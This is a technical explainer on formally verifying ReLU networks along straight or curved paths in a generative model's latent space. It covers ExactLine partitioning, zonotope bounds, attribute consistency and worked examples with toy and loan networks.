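# Exact and approximate analysis of neural networks along a line in a generator's latent space

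## ReLU networks, generators and what a certificate claims

A generative neural network turns a short list of numbers into an image. As its input moves along a straight line from one list to another, the image changes gradually. For example, a head that faces left turns until it faces right. Suppose a second network reports whether the person in an image is bald. Turning the head doesn't change whether someone is bald, so the answer should stay the same along the whole line. The line contains infinitely many images, so this can't be checked by testing them one at a time. Neural network verification is the branch of computer science that proves statements about trained networks, and since 2019 it has had methods that handle such a line as a whole. They can prove that the second network is right on every image of the line, or bound the share of the line on which it is right. These methods depend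 on the line having only one dimension, which is their main limitation.

### Networks with straight pieces

A neural network is a chain of layers, each made up of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, sums the results and adds a constant, which together form an affine function. It then passes the result through an activation function, often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero and leaves all others unchanged. The smallest example in Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) amounts to a single neuron that computes max(0, 2x + 1). Its output is zero up to x = −1/2, then rises with slope 2.

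A ReLU network is a network whose only non-affine operation is ReLU. It can include convolutional layers, which are standard in image networks, because they apply the same small weighted sum to every region of an image and are therefore affine. A network with sigmoid activations does not qualify, since the sigmoid is a smooth curve with no straight segments.

Without ReLU, a hundred layers would be equivalent to one, because an affine function of an affine function is again affine (doubling 3x + 1 and subtracting 4 gives 6x − 2). With ReLU, the network is affine only locally. As long as every neuron's input keeps its sign, each ReLU either always passes its input through or always outputs zero, so the whole network acts as one affine map. When some neuron's input changes sign, the network can switch to another affine map. The two maps agree at the switching point because ReLU has no jump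 at zero.

The resulting function is piecewise linear. Under the usual definition, given in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016), this means that finitely many flat-sided regions cover the input space and the function is affine on each of them. "Piecewise affine" would be the accurate name, as *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) remarks, but "piecewise linear" is the standard term. The composition of two continuous piecewise linear functions is also continuous and piecewise linear, and *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) uses this fact to extend the property layer by layer to the entire network. Conversely, any continuous piecewise linear function can be represented exactly by a ReLU network.

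Two neurons are enough to illustrate this. Let p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(x − 1), and let the output score be s = p − 2q.

| x | p | q | s = p − 2q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

For negative x, both neurons output zero, and so does the network. Between 0 and 1, only p is active and s = x. Above 1, both are active and s = x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x. The function has three pieces, with breaks at 0 and 1.

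Adding a second layer with one neuron, ReLU(s − 0.5), gives an output that is zero until x = 0.5, rises to 0.5 at x = 1, falls back to zero at x = 1.5 and stays there. The breaks are now at 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The new neuron creates the ones at 0.5 and 1.5, because its input crosses zero once while rising and once while falling. The input to a neuron in a deep layer can cross zero many times, so the number of pieces can grow quickly with depth.

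### From a latent code to a bent path

An autoencoder is a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the code. Used by itself, the decoder is a generator that produces an image from any code, including codes that don't come from a photograph. In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) trained autoencoders on 64-by-64-pixel celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset, with codes of 32 or 64 numbers.

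Moving in a straight line through a well-trained generator's latent space tends to change a recognisable feature of the output. For example, suppose e₁ encodes a photograph of a head and e₂ encodes its mirror image. Decoding the points e₁ + α(e₂ − e₁) as α runs from 0 to 1 turns the head through roughly the intermediate poses. The segment from e₁ to e₂ is the latent path.

The walk is straight in latent space but generally bends in pixel space, where each image is a point with one coordinate per pixel. The generator is piecewise linear, and the path may change direction whenever one of the generator's neurons switches on or off. The two neurons above can serve as a toy generator. Let x be the latent code and (p, q) an image of two pixels, with brightness from 0 for black to 2 for white. As x goes from 0 to 2, the image moves straight from (0, 0) to (1, 0), turns, and moves straight to (2,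 1).

A straight line in pixel space between the same two end images would be a cross-fade. Its midpoint is their pixel-wise average, (1, 0.5), which the toy generator never produces. For the turning head, the average is a double exposure of two faces looking in opposite directions. Mirman and colleagues emphasise this example. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, so any convex set that contains both end images also contains the double exposure. A verifier that encloses the path in one convex set must therefore also account for the detector's behaviour on the double exposure, which is not a view of the turning head.

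### Proofs, tests and soundness

The network under study is the attribute detector, a classifier that detects attributes such as "bald". Mirman and colleagues trained one with an output for each of CelebA's 40 attributes. It classifies an attribute as present when the matching output is positive. In the toy example, the score s = p − 2q corresponds to such an output.

A certificate is a proof that a stated property holds for every input in a given set. For example, the formulas for the toy's pieces give a two-line proof that the score is never negative for x between 0 and 2. Testing runs the network on only finitely many inputs, so it can miss inputs where a property fails. The toy's score is at most 0.5 on half the path, but tests at x = 0.6, 1 and 1.4 give scores of 0.6, 1 and 0.6.

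More samples would expose that mistake, but no finite number rules out a narrower dip between two neighbouring samples. For example, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, examined a network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, along a line of head-on encounters. They found a short stretch of "strong left" advice inside a long stretch of "weak left", and a plot made from samples missed it. A computer can store only finitely many images, but as Albarghouthi points out, there are still far too many to run them all through the network.

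Random sampling supports statistical statements. Mirman and colleagues ran it for comparison at 99.99% confidence, which, unlike a valid proof, leaves a small chance that the stated interval is wrong.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a verification method as sound if every property it certifies is true, and complete if it certifies every true property. Nobody gives up soundness, since an unsound certificate gives no more assurance than a test. But verification is NP-hard for general input regions, which means that no known algorithm solves all cases in reasonable time, so many tools are sound but incomplete. They compute bounds that are certain to enclose the true values. If the bounds satisfy the property, so does the network. If they don't, the property may still be true, because the bounds may be too loose. *FAME* (2026) calls this outcome a "don't know" state.

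Nearly all of this work proves results about a network as a function on real numbers, but the deployed program rounds. Albarghouthi mentions that a network proved robust in real arithmetic may not be robust at the level of bits, and *No Soundness in the Real World* uses the difference between the full-precision model and its deployed version to mislead sound verifiers.

### Boxes and zonotopes

The simplest way to enclose infinitely many values is a box, which gives each neuron a lower and an upper bound. Interval arithmetic carries a box through the network one operation at a time. For example, a neuron might compute ReLU(2a − 3b + 1), where a and b both lie between 0 and 1. The sum is smallest when a = 0 and b = 1, which gives −2, and largest when a = 1 and b = 0, which gives 3. The bounds of b swap roles because its weight is negative. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying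 it to −2 and 3 gives the bounds on the neuron's output, 0 and 3.

That answer is exact if a and b vary independently. But if the inputs come from a line on which a and b are always equal, the sum is 1 − a and the output lies between 0 and 1. The computed interval is then three times as wide as necessary, because a box cannot represent how two values vary together.

The same loss makes the toy certificate fail. For x between 0 and 2, interval arithmetic puts p between 0 and 2 and q between 0 and 1, so it puts the score p − 2q between −2 and 2. The true range is 0 to 1, so the score is never negative, but these bounds are too loose to prove it.

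A zonotope keeps some of the dependence between neurons that a box discards. It represents each neuron's value as a constant plus a weighted sum of shared variables ε₁, ε₂, …, each ranging from −1 to 1. For example, the pair (2 + ε₁, 2 + ε₁) describes the line segment from (1, 1) to (3, 3), whereas the tightest box around that segment is a full square. A zonotope is a flat-sided shape symmetric about its centre, and applying an affine map to one gives exactly another zonotope.

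ReLU is harder. When a neuron's input can take both signs, its graph over that range has a kink, and Albarghouthi's construction covers the kink with a parallelogram. With bounds l < 0 < u on the input, the parallelogram has slope λ = u/(u − l), and its height requires one fresh variable with coefficient u(1 − λ)/2. In the toy example x = 1 + ε₁. The neuron p always has a non-negative input, so p = 1 + ε₁ as well. The input to q is ε₁, which runs from −1 to 1, so λ = 0.5 and the construction gives

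q = 0.25 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₂.

In the score p − 2q, the two ε₁ terms cancel, leaving 0.5 − 0.5ε₂, which ranges from 0 to 1. Zonotope analysis therefore proves the property that box analysis could not, and in this example the range it gives is exact.

The zonotope for the pair (p, q) is convex, so it contains the average image (1, 0.5). That did no harm because the toy detector is affine. A detector with ReLUs of its own may give the right answer along the bent path and a wrong one on the average image, and then no single convex set containing the path's images will yield a proof. Replacing the set of values that can occur with a larger convex set is called convex relaxation, and boxes and zonotopes are both examples. A proof that fails with one large set can succeed with several small ones. *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) works through a small network whose property can be proved with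 two separate zonotopes but not with a box or a single zonotope.

### Claims about the whole path and about a fraction of it

A deterministic claim covers every point on the path. Mirman and colleagues write it as f[X] ⊆ Y, where X is the set of inputs (here a segment of codes) and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. An example is "the detector reports 'not bald' for every image on the path", which a single image reported as bald would refute.

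Often the claim is false, and it is then useful to know on how much of the path the property fails. A probabilistic claim is that a code drawn at random from the path satisfies the property with a probability between l and u. If the draw is uniform, this probability is the fraction of the path on which the property holds. With l = 0.95 and u = 1, for example, the detector finds the attribute on at least 95% of the path. In the toy example, the score exceeds 0.5 on exactly half the path, so the bounds l = 0.4 and u = 0.6 would be correct, with a width of 0.2. The bounds l = 0 and u = 1 would also be correct, but they are uninformative because they hold for any property.

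The fraction measures length in latent space. In the toy example's pixel space, the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0) has length 1 and the segment from (1, 0) to (2, 1) has length √2, yet each counts as half because each corresponds to half the range of x.

A fraction of 1 is also slightly weaker than a deterministic claim. The toy score is zero at x = 0 and x = 2 and positive everywhere between them. Two points have no length, so the fraction of the path with a positive score is 1, but the deterministic claim that the score is positive on the whole path is false.

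### Where the methods came from

Sotoudeh and Thakur presented their algorithm ExactLine at NeurIPS in 2019. It divides a line segment into pieces so that a network is affine on each one. Earlier tools accepted high-dimensional input regions but traded precision against speed. Sotoudeh and Thakur argued that an analysis could be both precise and fast if it handled fewer input dimensions, and they tested this on image classifiers and on ACAS Xu.

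Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, at ETH Zurich, applied this analysis to generators, where the number of pieces can become too large to handle. Their system ApproxLine (2020) keeps some pieces exact and encloses others in boxes. With two more co-authors, they published an extended version, GenProve, in *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (2021) at the programming-languages conference PLDI. The approach was still unusual in 2023, when Hanspal wrote in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks Against LVM Based Specifications* that most formal verification made no use of generative models. That year, *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* introduced another framework of this kind, GCERT, which represents changes to an image as directions in a generator's latent space.

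## Setting up the question: endpoints, path and property

Before any computation, the analyst must choose the two latent codes at the ends of the path, the generator, the detector, and the answer that counts as correct. The proof covers only those choices, so a valid proof can still concern images of little interest.

### Choosing the endpoints

The most direct endpoints are the codes of two photographs. Mirman and colleagues drew 100 pairs at random from CelebA, each showing the same person twice with the same labels for all 40 attributes. Since the labels match, there is no obvious reason for any of the detector's predictions to change along the path.

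The head-turning example uses a photograph and its mirror image as endpoints. None of the 40 attributes describes head pose, so all the answers should again stay the same.

The second endpoint can be computed from the first instead of taken from a photograph. Mirman and colleagues also took the code e₁ of one face and set e₂ = e₁ + 2m, where m is a direction in latent space that adds a mustache. Here the answer about the mustache should change and the other 39 should stay the same.

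In every case, the path starts at a reconstruction of the photograph. The code has at most 64 numbers, while the image has 12,288, so the decoded face resembles the photograph but doesn't match it. A certificate for the path therefore doesn't cover the original photograph.

### Attribute vectors

The direction m is an attribute vector. Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015) computed such vectors in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*. They trained an autoencoder on CelebA without the labels and encoded the images. For each attribute, they took the mean code of the images that have it and subtracted the mean code of the images that don't. Mirman and colleagues applied this method to 80,000 training images to get their mustache vector.

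Averaging cancels features that vary independently of the attribute, but not those that tend to occur with it. Larsen and colleagues expected this problem with pairs such as heavy makeup and lipstick, and saw that their vectors closely linked mustaches with being male.

*Sampling Generative Networks* (White, 2016) gives figures for smiles in CelebA that we can use to estimate the size of this effect. Men make up about 35% of the smiling faces and 48% of the others. Suppose smiling shifts a code by s, being male shifts it by g, and the shifts add. The mean code of the smiling faces then contains s + 0.35g and the mean code of the rest contains 0.48g, so the difference is s − 0.13g. Subtracting this vector from a code removes the smile and adds 0.13g, which makes the face slightly more male.

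White ran an online service that added and removed smiles, and this bias was visible in its results. He corrected the bias by repeating images in the data until the attributes were balanced, which makes the g terms cancel.

Labels can also be systematically wrong. People seem to have labelled darker images as blurry more often, so White's vector for removing blur also brightened the face. He replaced it with a vector that needed no labels, which he computed by blurring a large set of images with a filter, encoding both versions and subtracting the means.

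This matters for reading a certificate. If the mustache vector also makes a face more male, a detector that changes its answer on a related attribute may be reporting a real change in the image. That the other attributes are independent of the mustache is an assumption about the vector, and the proof doesn't check it. (Yuan, Wang and Su, who developed GCERT, name independence as one of two key properties of latent directions, along with continuity.)

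### The property and attribute consistency

Write n_D for the generator, n_A for the detector and e(α) = e₁ + α(e₂ − e₁) for the path. For attribute i, the composed network gives

F_i(α) = n_A(n_D(e(α)))_i,

which is one number for each α between 0 and 1. The detector reports the attribute wherever F_i(α) is positive. The images have thousands of dimensions, but the question is now about the graph of a function of one variable. If both networks are piecewise linear, that graph is a zigzag with finitely many corners.

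The same form works for a classifier that picks the class with the highest score. It picks class t wherever F_t − F_j is positive for every other class j, and each of these differences is also piecewise linear.

The deterministic claim is that F_i keeps its sign on the whole path. Attribute consistency is the probabilistic version. Mirman and colleagues define it as

C_i(e₁, e₂) = Pr[sign n_A(n_D(e))_i = t], with e uniform on the segment from e₁ to e₂,

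where t = sign n_A(n_D(e₁))_i is the detector's answer at the start of the path.

In the toy example from the previous section, let the detector report an attribute when the score exceeds 0.5. At the start, x = 0, the detector reports "absent". The score exceeds 0.5 on half the path, so the detector still reports "absent" on the other half, and the attribute consistency is 0.5.

A consistent detector isn't necessarily correct. For example, a detector that calls nobody bald has a consistency of 1 on every path. If a label is available, it can replace t, as in the mustache test, where Mirman and colleagues used the photograph's own labels.

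Consistency also depends on the direction of the path. If the answer changes once, at α = 0.8, consistency is 0.8 from e₁ to e₂ and 0.2 from e₂ to e₁.

Mirman and colleagues often report the mean of C_i over many pairs and all 40 attributes. A mean of 0.95 could come from 40 attributes that each fail on a twentieth of the path, or from 38 that never fail and two that flip almost immediately.

### Who is at fault when the answer changes

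Suppose the detector classifies the first 70% of a path as "not bald" and the rest as "bald". The computation is the same whether the detector misclassified a forehead seen from the side as a bald head or was right because the generator produced less and less hair along the path.

Someone who trusts one of the two networks, the generator or the detector, will take the result as a fault in the other. Mirman and colleagues describe both uses and add that someone who trusts neither can still check whether the two networks agree. This check requires no assumption about either network, but it proves less, because the generator could remove the hair while the detector keeps outputting "not bald", and the consistency would still be 1.

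Trusting the generator is a substantial assumption. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which also uses generative models to specify which images a classifier must handle, acknowledges as a limitation that the specification is only as good as the generator's model of real-world changes. It recommends that people inspect the generated changes and any counterexamples. For a latent path, that means decoding a few dozen points and looking at the images. This proves nothing about the detector, but it can reveal that a path isn't worth certifying.

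The expected answer can vary with the input. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark in which a generator draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the estimate must stay close to the requested value. Either network could cause a mismatch, so the benchmark tests whether the two agree. Another benchmark in the same competition connects a generator of runway images to a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft. That benchmark is meant to test the controller, so the generator has to be trusted.

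### What "uniform" means

Attribute consistency measures latent length, so it can give little weight to a large visible change. For example, if the head does most of its turning in the middle fifth of the path, those poses together count for only one fifth of the total.

A consistency of 0.95 also doesn't mean that the detector will be wrong on 5% of photographs in use. Most portrait photographs show people who roughly face the camera, and a uniform draw doesn't reflect that.

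Consistency also depends on where the path ends. If an answer flips once, after adding 1.2m to the code, the consistency is 0.6 on the path to e₁ + 2m and 1 on the path to e₁ + m. The factor of 2 in the mustache test is a choice, and nothing in latent space marks the point where a mustache is complete.

Mirman and colleagues' definitions allow other distributions on the segment, although their evaluation uses only the uniform one. Someone who knew how often each head pose occurs could weight the path accordingly, but would first have to work out which α produces which pose.

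### The middle of a straight path

Many generators learn to decode latent codes drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, in which the coordinates are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. The squared norm of a code with d coordinates is a sum of d terms that average 1, so the norm (the code's length) is close to √d. With 64 coordinates, the norm is about 8, with a standard deviation of about 0.7.

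The midpoint of two independent codes a and b has coordinates (aⱼ + bⱼ)/2, each with variance (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2. Its squared norm averages 32, so its norm is about 5.7. Only about 3 in 10,000 random codes lie that close to the origin. A straight path between two ordinary codes therefore passes through codes that the generator rarely received in training.

White gives the same calculation for 100 dimensions, where the norm falls from about 10 to 7, and shows generated images that get worse towards the centre of a straight path. *Optimal transport maps for distribution preserving operations on latent spaces* (2017) finds that the distributions of squared norms for random codes and for midpoints barely overlap. *Addressing degeneracies in latent interpolation for diffusion models* (2025) reports washed-out images with little detail in diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise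 in many steps.

How much of this applies to a given path depends on how different its endpoints are. The codes of a face and its mirror image presumably have much in common. If their coordinates had a correlation of 0.8, for example, the midpoint's norm would be about 7.6, which is unremarkable. The codes of two unrelated faces are closer to independent. The calculation doesn't apply to a path along an attribute vector, where the norm may grow.

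Images near the middle of the path may not be realistic faces, so an error there is weaker evidence against the detector than an error near an end. A proof about codes near the middle is still as valid as any other.

The usual remedy is spherical linear interpolation, or slerp, which White took from computer animation. With θ for the angle between the two codes and μ running from 0 to 1, the formula is

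slerp(e₁, e₂; μ) = [sin((1 − μ)θ) / sin θ] e₁ + [sin(μθ) / sin θ] e₂.

Independent codes in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. With θ = 90°, the slerp midpoint is (e₁ + e₂)/√2, and its norm is again 8. *Linear combinations of latents in generative models* (2024) calls slerp the standard method in more recent models.

*Semantic Interpolation in Implicit Models* (2017) argues that slerp destroys the simple vector arithmetic that attribute vectors depend on, and tries to remove the mismatch while keeping straight paths. *Optimal transport maps* finds that slerp doesn't reproduce the distribution of random codes exactly either, though *A Geometric Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2023) shows that the discrepancy vanishes as the dimension grows.

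The main problem for verification is that the path is now an arc. On a straight segment, the input to a first-layer neuron changes at a constant rate, so it crosses zero at most once, and its values at the two ends determine all the values between them. On an arc, the input has the form a cos φ + b sin φ + c, where φ is the angle travelled, so it can cross zero twice, and the two end values no longer determine the rest. ExactLine takes a line segment as input, so it can't handle the arc without modification.

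The analysis can handle a chain of short chords in place of an arc. If four equal chords replace a 90° arc of radius 8, the norm never falls below 8 cos 11.25°, or about 7.85, so every latent code on the chords has a typical norm. The proof covers only the chords, not the arc itself.

### Which layers are allowed

Exact analysis requires the composed network to be piecewise linear, so every layer between the latent code and the final score must be piecewise linear too. The table lists common layers.

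| Layer | Piecewise linear? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, convolution, transposed convolution | Yes | Affine |
| Batch normalization at inference | Yes | Subtracts a fixed mean and divides by a fixed standard deviation, then rescales |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | Yes | Two straight pieces that meet at zero |
| Max-pooling | Yes | Passes on its largest input and switches when another overtakes it |
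| Tanh, sigmoid | No | Smooth curves |
| Layer normalization | No | Divides by a standard deviation that depends on the current input |
| Softmax attention | No | Uses exponentials and multiplies one function of the input by another |

A transposed convolution is an affine layer that generators use to enlarge an image. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small constant, such as 0.01. Ordinary ReLUs can express both leaky ReLU and max-pooling, since the larger of a and b is b + ReLU(a − b). Batch normalization is affine only after training, because during training its mean and standard deviation depend on the other images in the batch.

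Sotoudeh and Thakur also give a general algorithm that handles any other piecewise linear layer. However, supported layers can still be slow to analyze, and they found that max-pooling takes up most of the computation time in very large networks.

Attention is not piecewise linear, even without its exponentials. It multiplies weights computed from the input by values also computed from the input. If both grow in proportion to α along a path, their product grows as α².

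If the detector ends in a sigmoid, one can delete it and check the sign of its input, because a sigmoid exceeds 0.5 exactly when its input is positive. A tanh at the end of the generator is an obstacle because the whole detector comes after it, so it cannot be removed in the same way. The decoder that Larsen and colleagues built ends in a tanh, which keeps pixel values between −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues avoided this problem with a decoder that has two fully connected layers and two transposed convolutions. A ReLU follows each layer except the last, whose output goes straight to the detector.

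The drawback is that nothing keeps the pixel values within the valid range. Clipping them to between −1 and 1 would, and it is also piecewise linear, since ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1 equals x in that range and is constant outside it. But replacing a trained generator's tanh with clipping creates a different generator, and the proof would apply to the new one.

### Transformer and diffusion generators

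Image generators built on transformers, the architecture based on attention, fail the checklist at every attention layer. A path through them therefore cannot be partitioned exactly, but sound bounds are still possible. The road-scene benchmark in VNN-COMP, an annual competition between verification tools, includes vision transformers as well as convolutional networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists the benchmark's networks at 500,000 to 68 million parameters. The decoder that Mirman and colleagues verified has about 74,000 neurons, which is a different measure of size.

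The benchmark's images are only 32 or 64 pixels wide, and the input has five numbers: the distance and four that control the surroundings. Each specification limits these numbers to small ranges, so it describes a small box around one scene rather than a path between two scenes. Attention is still hard for the tools. In a separate benchmark of transformer classifiers, Ladner and colleagues describe models cut down to two or three layers, with batch normalization in place of layer normalization.

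A tool that accepts boxes can also accept a line if an affine first layer is added to map α to e₁ + α(e₂ − e₁). The input is then the single number α, between 0 and 1. The leading tool in the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, also supports trigonometric functions, so in principle it could handle a slerp arc the same way. The bounds would be sound but could be too loose to prove anything on a long path.

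Diffusion models are harder still to verify, because they run a large network many times to produce one image, and a verifier would have to carry its bounds through every run. *Cert-LAS* (2026) concerns a different guarantee, that a watermark in a text-to-image diffusion model survives changes to the model's weights. It reports that certification methods for small classifiers don't transfer directly to such models.

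Randomized smoothing only has to run the networks, not analyze their layers, so attention is no obstacle. *Interpretable but Fragile* (2026) uses it to certify classifiers on generated images. The method adds Gaussian noise to a latent code many times, decodes each noisy code and takes the classifier's majority answer. It then uses the size of the majority to compute a radius within which that answer can't change. The guarantee covers a ball around one code, in every latent direction, and applies to the majority vote rather than to the classifier itself. It is statistical because the size of the majority is estimated from samples.

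## Computing the exact partition of a line segment

Given any piecewise linear network f and any segment from a point Q to a point R in its input space, ExactLine finds every point on the segment where f switches from one affine map to another. For a latent path, Q and R are the codes e₁ and e₂, and f is the generator followed by the detector.

### The definition

Sotoudeh and Thakur define the exact partition of f on the segment QR as an ordered list of points (P₁, P₂, …, Pₙ) that meets three conditions:

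- The list starts at Q and ends at R.
- The segments between neighbouring points cover QR and overlap only at their ends.
- On each of these segments, f agrees with some affine map.

The list contains no matrices and needs none. An affine map preserves ratios along a line, so a point 30% of the way from P₁ to P₂ has an output 30% of the way from f(P₁) to f(P₂). For any β between 0 and 1,

f((1 − β)Pᵢ + βPᵢ₊₁) = (1 − β)f(Pᵢ) + βf(Pᵢ₊₁).

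The points and their outputs therefore determine f on the whole segment.

The definition allows unnecessary points, because if we cut a piece in two, f is still affine on both halves. The valid partition with the fewest points is unique, and we can reach it by deleting each interior point where a single affine map fits both sides. On real networks the algorithm usually returns this partition anyway. Sotoudeh and Thakur attribute this to the high dimension of the functions, since a bend in any one of many outputs makes a cut necessary.

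### Affine and ReLU layers

An affine layer adds no cuts because it is the same affine map everywhere. Its partition is (Q, R), and the algorithm only has to apply the layer to the two endpoints.

For a ReLU layer, the algorithm looks at one neuron at a time. Let Qᵢ and Rᵢ be the inputs of neuron i at the two ends of the segment. At ratio α along the segment, the neuron's input is Qᵢ + α(Rᵢ − Qᵢ). This changes at a constant rate, so it crosses zero at most once. Setting it to zero gives the crossing ratio

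α = −Qᵢ / (Rᵢ − Qᵢ).

If the crossing ratio lies between 0 and 1, the algorithm adds a cut there. If it lies outside that range, the neuron would change sign only beyond the ends of the segment, so the algorithm adds no cut. If Rᵢ = Qᵢ, the formula doesn't apply, but the input is constant and never changes sign, so no cut is needed.

Sorting the cuts gives the partition. Between two neighbouring cuts, every neuron's input keeps its sign, so the layer multiplies each input by either 0 or 1, which is an affine map.

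A neuron crosses zero inside the segment exactly when Qᵢ and Rᵢ have opposite signs. The crossing ratio then equals |Qᵢ| / (|Qᵢ| + |Rᵢ|), which is easier to compute by hand.

### A loan applicant over ten years

Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with a tiny network for loan applications. It takes a person's age and income (in thousands of dollars) and returns an approval score y₁ and a premium y₂, charged on top of a baseline:

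y₁ = ReLU(−1.7 × age + 1.0 × income + 3)

y₂ = ReLU(2.0 × age − 1.3 × income + 3)

A 20-year-old who earns $30,000 expects to earn $50,000 at age 30, with a steady rise in between. The segment therefore runs from Q = (20, 30) to R = (30, 50).

At Q, the two ReLU inputs are −34 + 30 + 3 = −1 and 40 − 39 + 3 = 4. At R, they are −51 + 50 + 3 = 2 and 60 − 65 + 3 = −2. Both inputs change linearly between Q and R, so the input to the score's neuron crosses zero 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3 of the way from Q to R, and the input to the premium's neuron crosses zero 4/(4 + 2) = 2/3 of the way. These points are an age of 23⅓ with an income of about $36,700, and an age of 26⅔ with an income of about $43,300.

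The cuts at 1/3 and 2/3 divide the ten years into three pieces. In the first, the score is 0 and the premium falls from 4 to 2. In the second, the score rises from 0 to 1 while the premium falls from 2 to 0. In the third, the score rises from 1 to 2 and the premium stays at 0.

Age 25 is halfway between the two cuts, so its outputs are the average of the outputs at the cuts, (0, 2) and (1, 0), which is (0.5, 1). Running the network directly gives the same answer: −42.5 + 40 + 3 = 0.5 and 50 − 52 + 3 = 1.

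### Cuts from later layers

After the ReLU layer, the path is no longer straight. In the loan example, it runs from (0, 4) to (0, 2), then to (1, 0), then to (2, 0). But each piece still maps to a straight segment, so the algorithm can use each segment as input to the next layer and look for cuts in the same way.

A cut found like this has a ratio measured along its own piece, and the algorithm has to convert it to a position on the original line. If the piece runs from ratio a to ratio b on that line and the new cut lies at ratio β along the piece, its position is

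a + β(b − a).

The conversion is valid because the earlier layers are affine on the piece and therefore preserve ratios.

Suppose we add a second layer, z = ReLU(y₁ − y₂), to the loan network. At the four points found so far, y₁ − y₂ equals −4, −2, 1 and 2. It changes sign only between the cuts at 1/3 and 2/3, where it goes from −2 to 1. It reaches zero 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3 of the way along that piece, so the new cut is at 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 5/9 on the original line.

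We can check this against the first layer's inputs, −1 + 3α and 4 − 6α. At α = 5/9 both equal 2/3, which is positive, so y₁ = y₂ = 2/3 and their difference is zero.

| Ratio | Age | Income ($1,000) | Origin | (y₁, y₂) | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 30 | Start | (0, 4) | 0 |
| 1/3 | 23.3 | 36.7 | Layer 1 | (0, 2) | 0 |
| 5/9 | 25.6 | 41.1 | Layer 2 | (2/3, 2/3) | 0 |
| 2/3 | 26.7 | 43.3 | Layer 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
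| 1 | 30 | 50 | End | (2, 0) | 2 |

For z alone, the cut at 1/3 is unnecessary, because z is zero from 0 to 5/9. The shortest partition therefore has endpoints 0, 5/9, 2/3 and 1. The algorithm still needed the cut at 1/3 to find the one at 5/9.

Repeating this step for each layer gives the partition for the whole network, although the number of pieces can multiply along the way.

The algorithm needs to treat a piece separately when a layer maps all of it to a single point, as z does on the pieces from 0 to 1/3 and from 1/3 to 5/9. The next layer receives a constant input along such a piece and can't add a cut there, so the algorithm keeps the piece as it is. With a third layer ReLU(z − 0.5), for example, the only new cut lies halfway between 5/9 and 2/3.

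A program has to check for this case because Sotoudeh and Thakur's conversion formula divides by the difference between the images of the piece's two ends, which is zero here. Their theorem assumes only that Q and R have different images, but their proof shows that the condition applies to the ends of each piece. For example, the toy score from the first section is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 2, but it rises to 1 in between, so neither of its two pieces collapses to a point.

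### Max-pooling

A max-pooling layer divides its inputs into small groups called windows and outputs the largest entry of each. Within a window, the layer is affine as long as the same entry stays largest. The algorithm follows the line from Q and adds a cut whenever a different entry becomes the largest.

If entry m is currently the largest, entry i draws level with it at ratio

α = (Qᵢ − Qₘ) / ((Rₘ − Qₘ) − (Rᵢ − Qᵢ)).

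The algorithm computes this ratio for every other entry and moves to the nearest value ahead of its current position. It adds a cut there, makes the corresponding entry the new leader and repeats the search. It stops when the leader is also the largest entry at R.

Suppose a window has three entries, where a falls from 4 to 1, b rises from 2 to 3 and c rises from 0 to 6. At the start, a is the largest. It equals c at 4/9, before it equals b at 1/2, so the algorithm adds a cut at 4/9. Since c is the largest entry at R, the search ends.

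Sotoudeh and Thakur's general algorithm for piecewise linear layers requires more computation here because it lists all the flat boundaries between a layer's affine regions and cuts the line at each one that separates Q from R. For max-pooling, these boundaries are where two entries are equal, so the algorithm would also cut at 2/5, where b meets c, and at 1/2, where a meets b, although neither meeting affects the maximum.

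An entry that stops being the largest can't become the largest again, because two straight lines cross at most once. A window of s entries therefore adds at most s − 1 cuts. After each cut, the algorithm compares the largest entry with all the others, so the work per window grows with s². If a ReLU directly follows the max-pooling layer, changes in which entry is largest don't affect the output while the maximum is below zero, and a combined version of the two steps skips them.

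Even so, Sotoudeh and Thakur report that the computation takes over an hour on large max-pooling networks for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, but seconds on medium-sized networks.

### What the program stores

For each cut, Sotoudeh and Thakur's program stores the ratio α along QR, the layer that introduced the cut, and the cut's image after the layers processed so far. It doesn't need to store the input point, which is Q + α(R − Q). For a latent path, we can use the layer numbers to keep only the cuts that the generator's layers introduced, which gives the partition of the generator alone.

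The images take up nearly all the memory. For example, a layer with 3 million outputs needs 12 megabytes per cut at four bytes per number, so 10,000 cuts would need 120 gigabytes. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that ImageNet-sized networks often required hundreds of gigabytes.

Their program limits this by dividing QR into sections when necessary. It can take one section through the entire network, keep the ratios and final outputs, and free the rest of the memory before starting the next.

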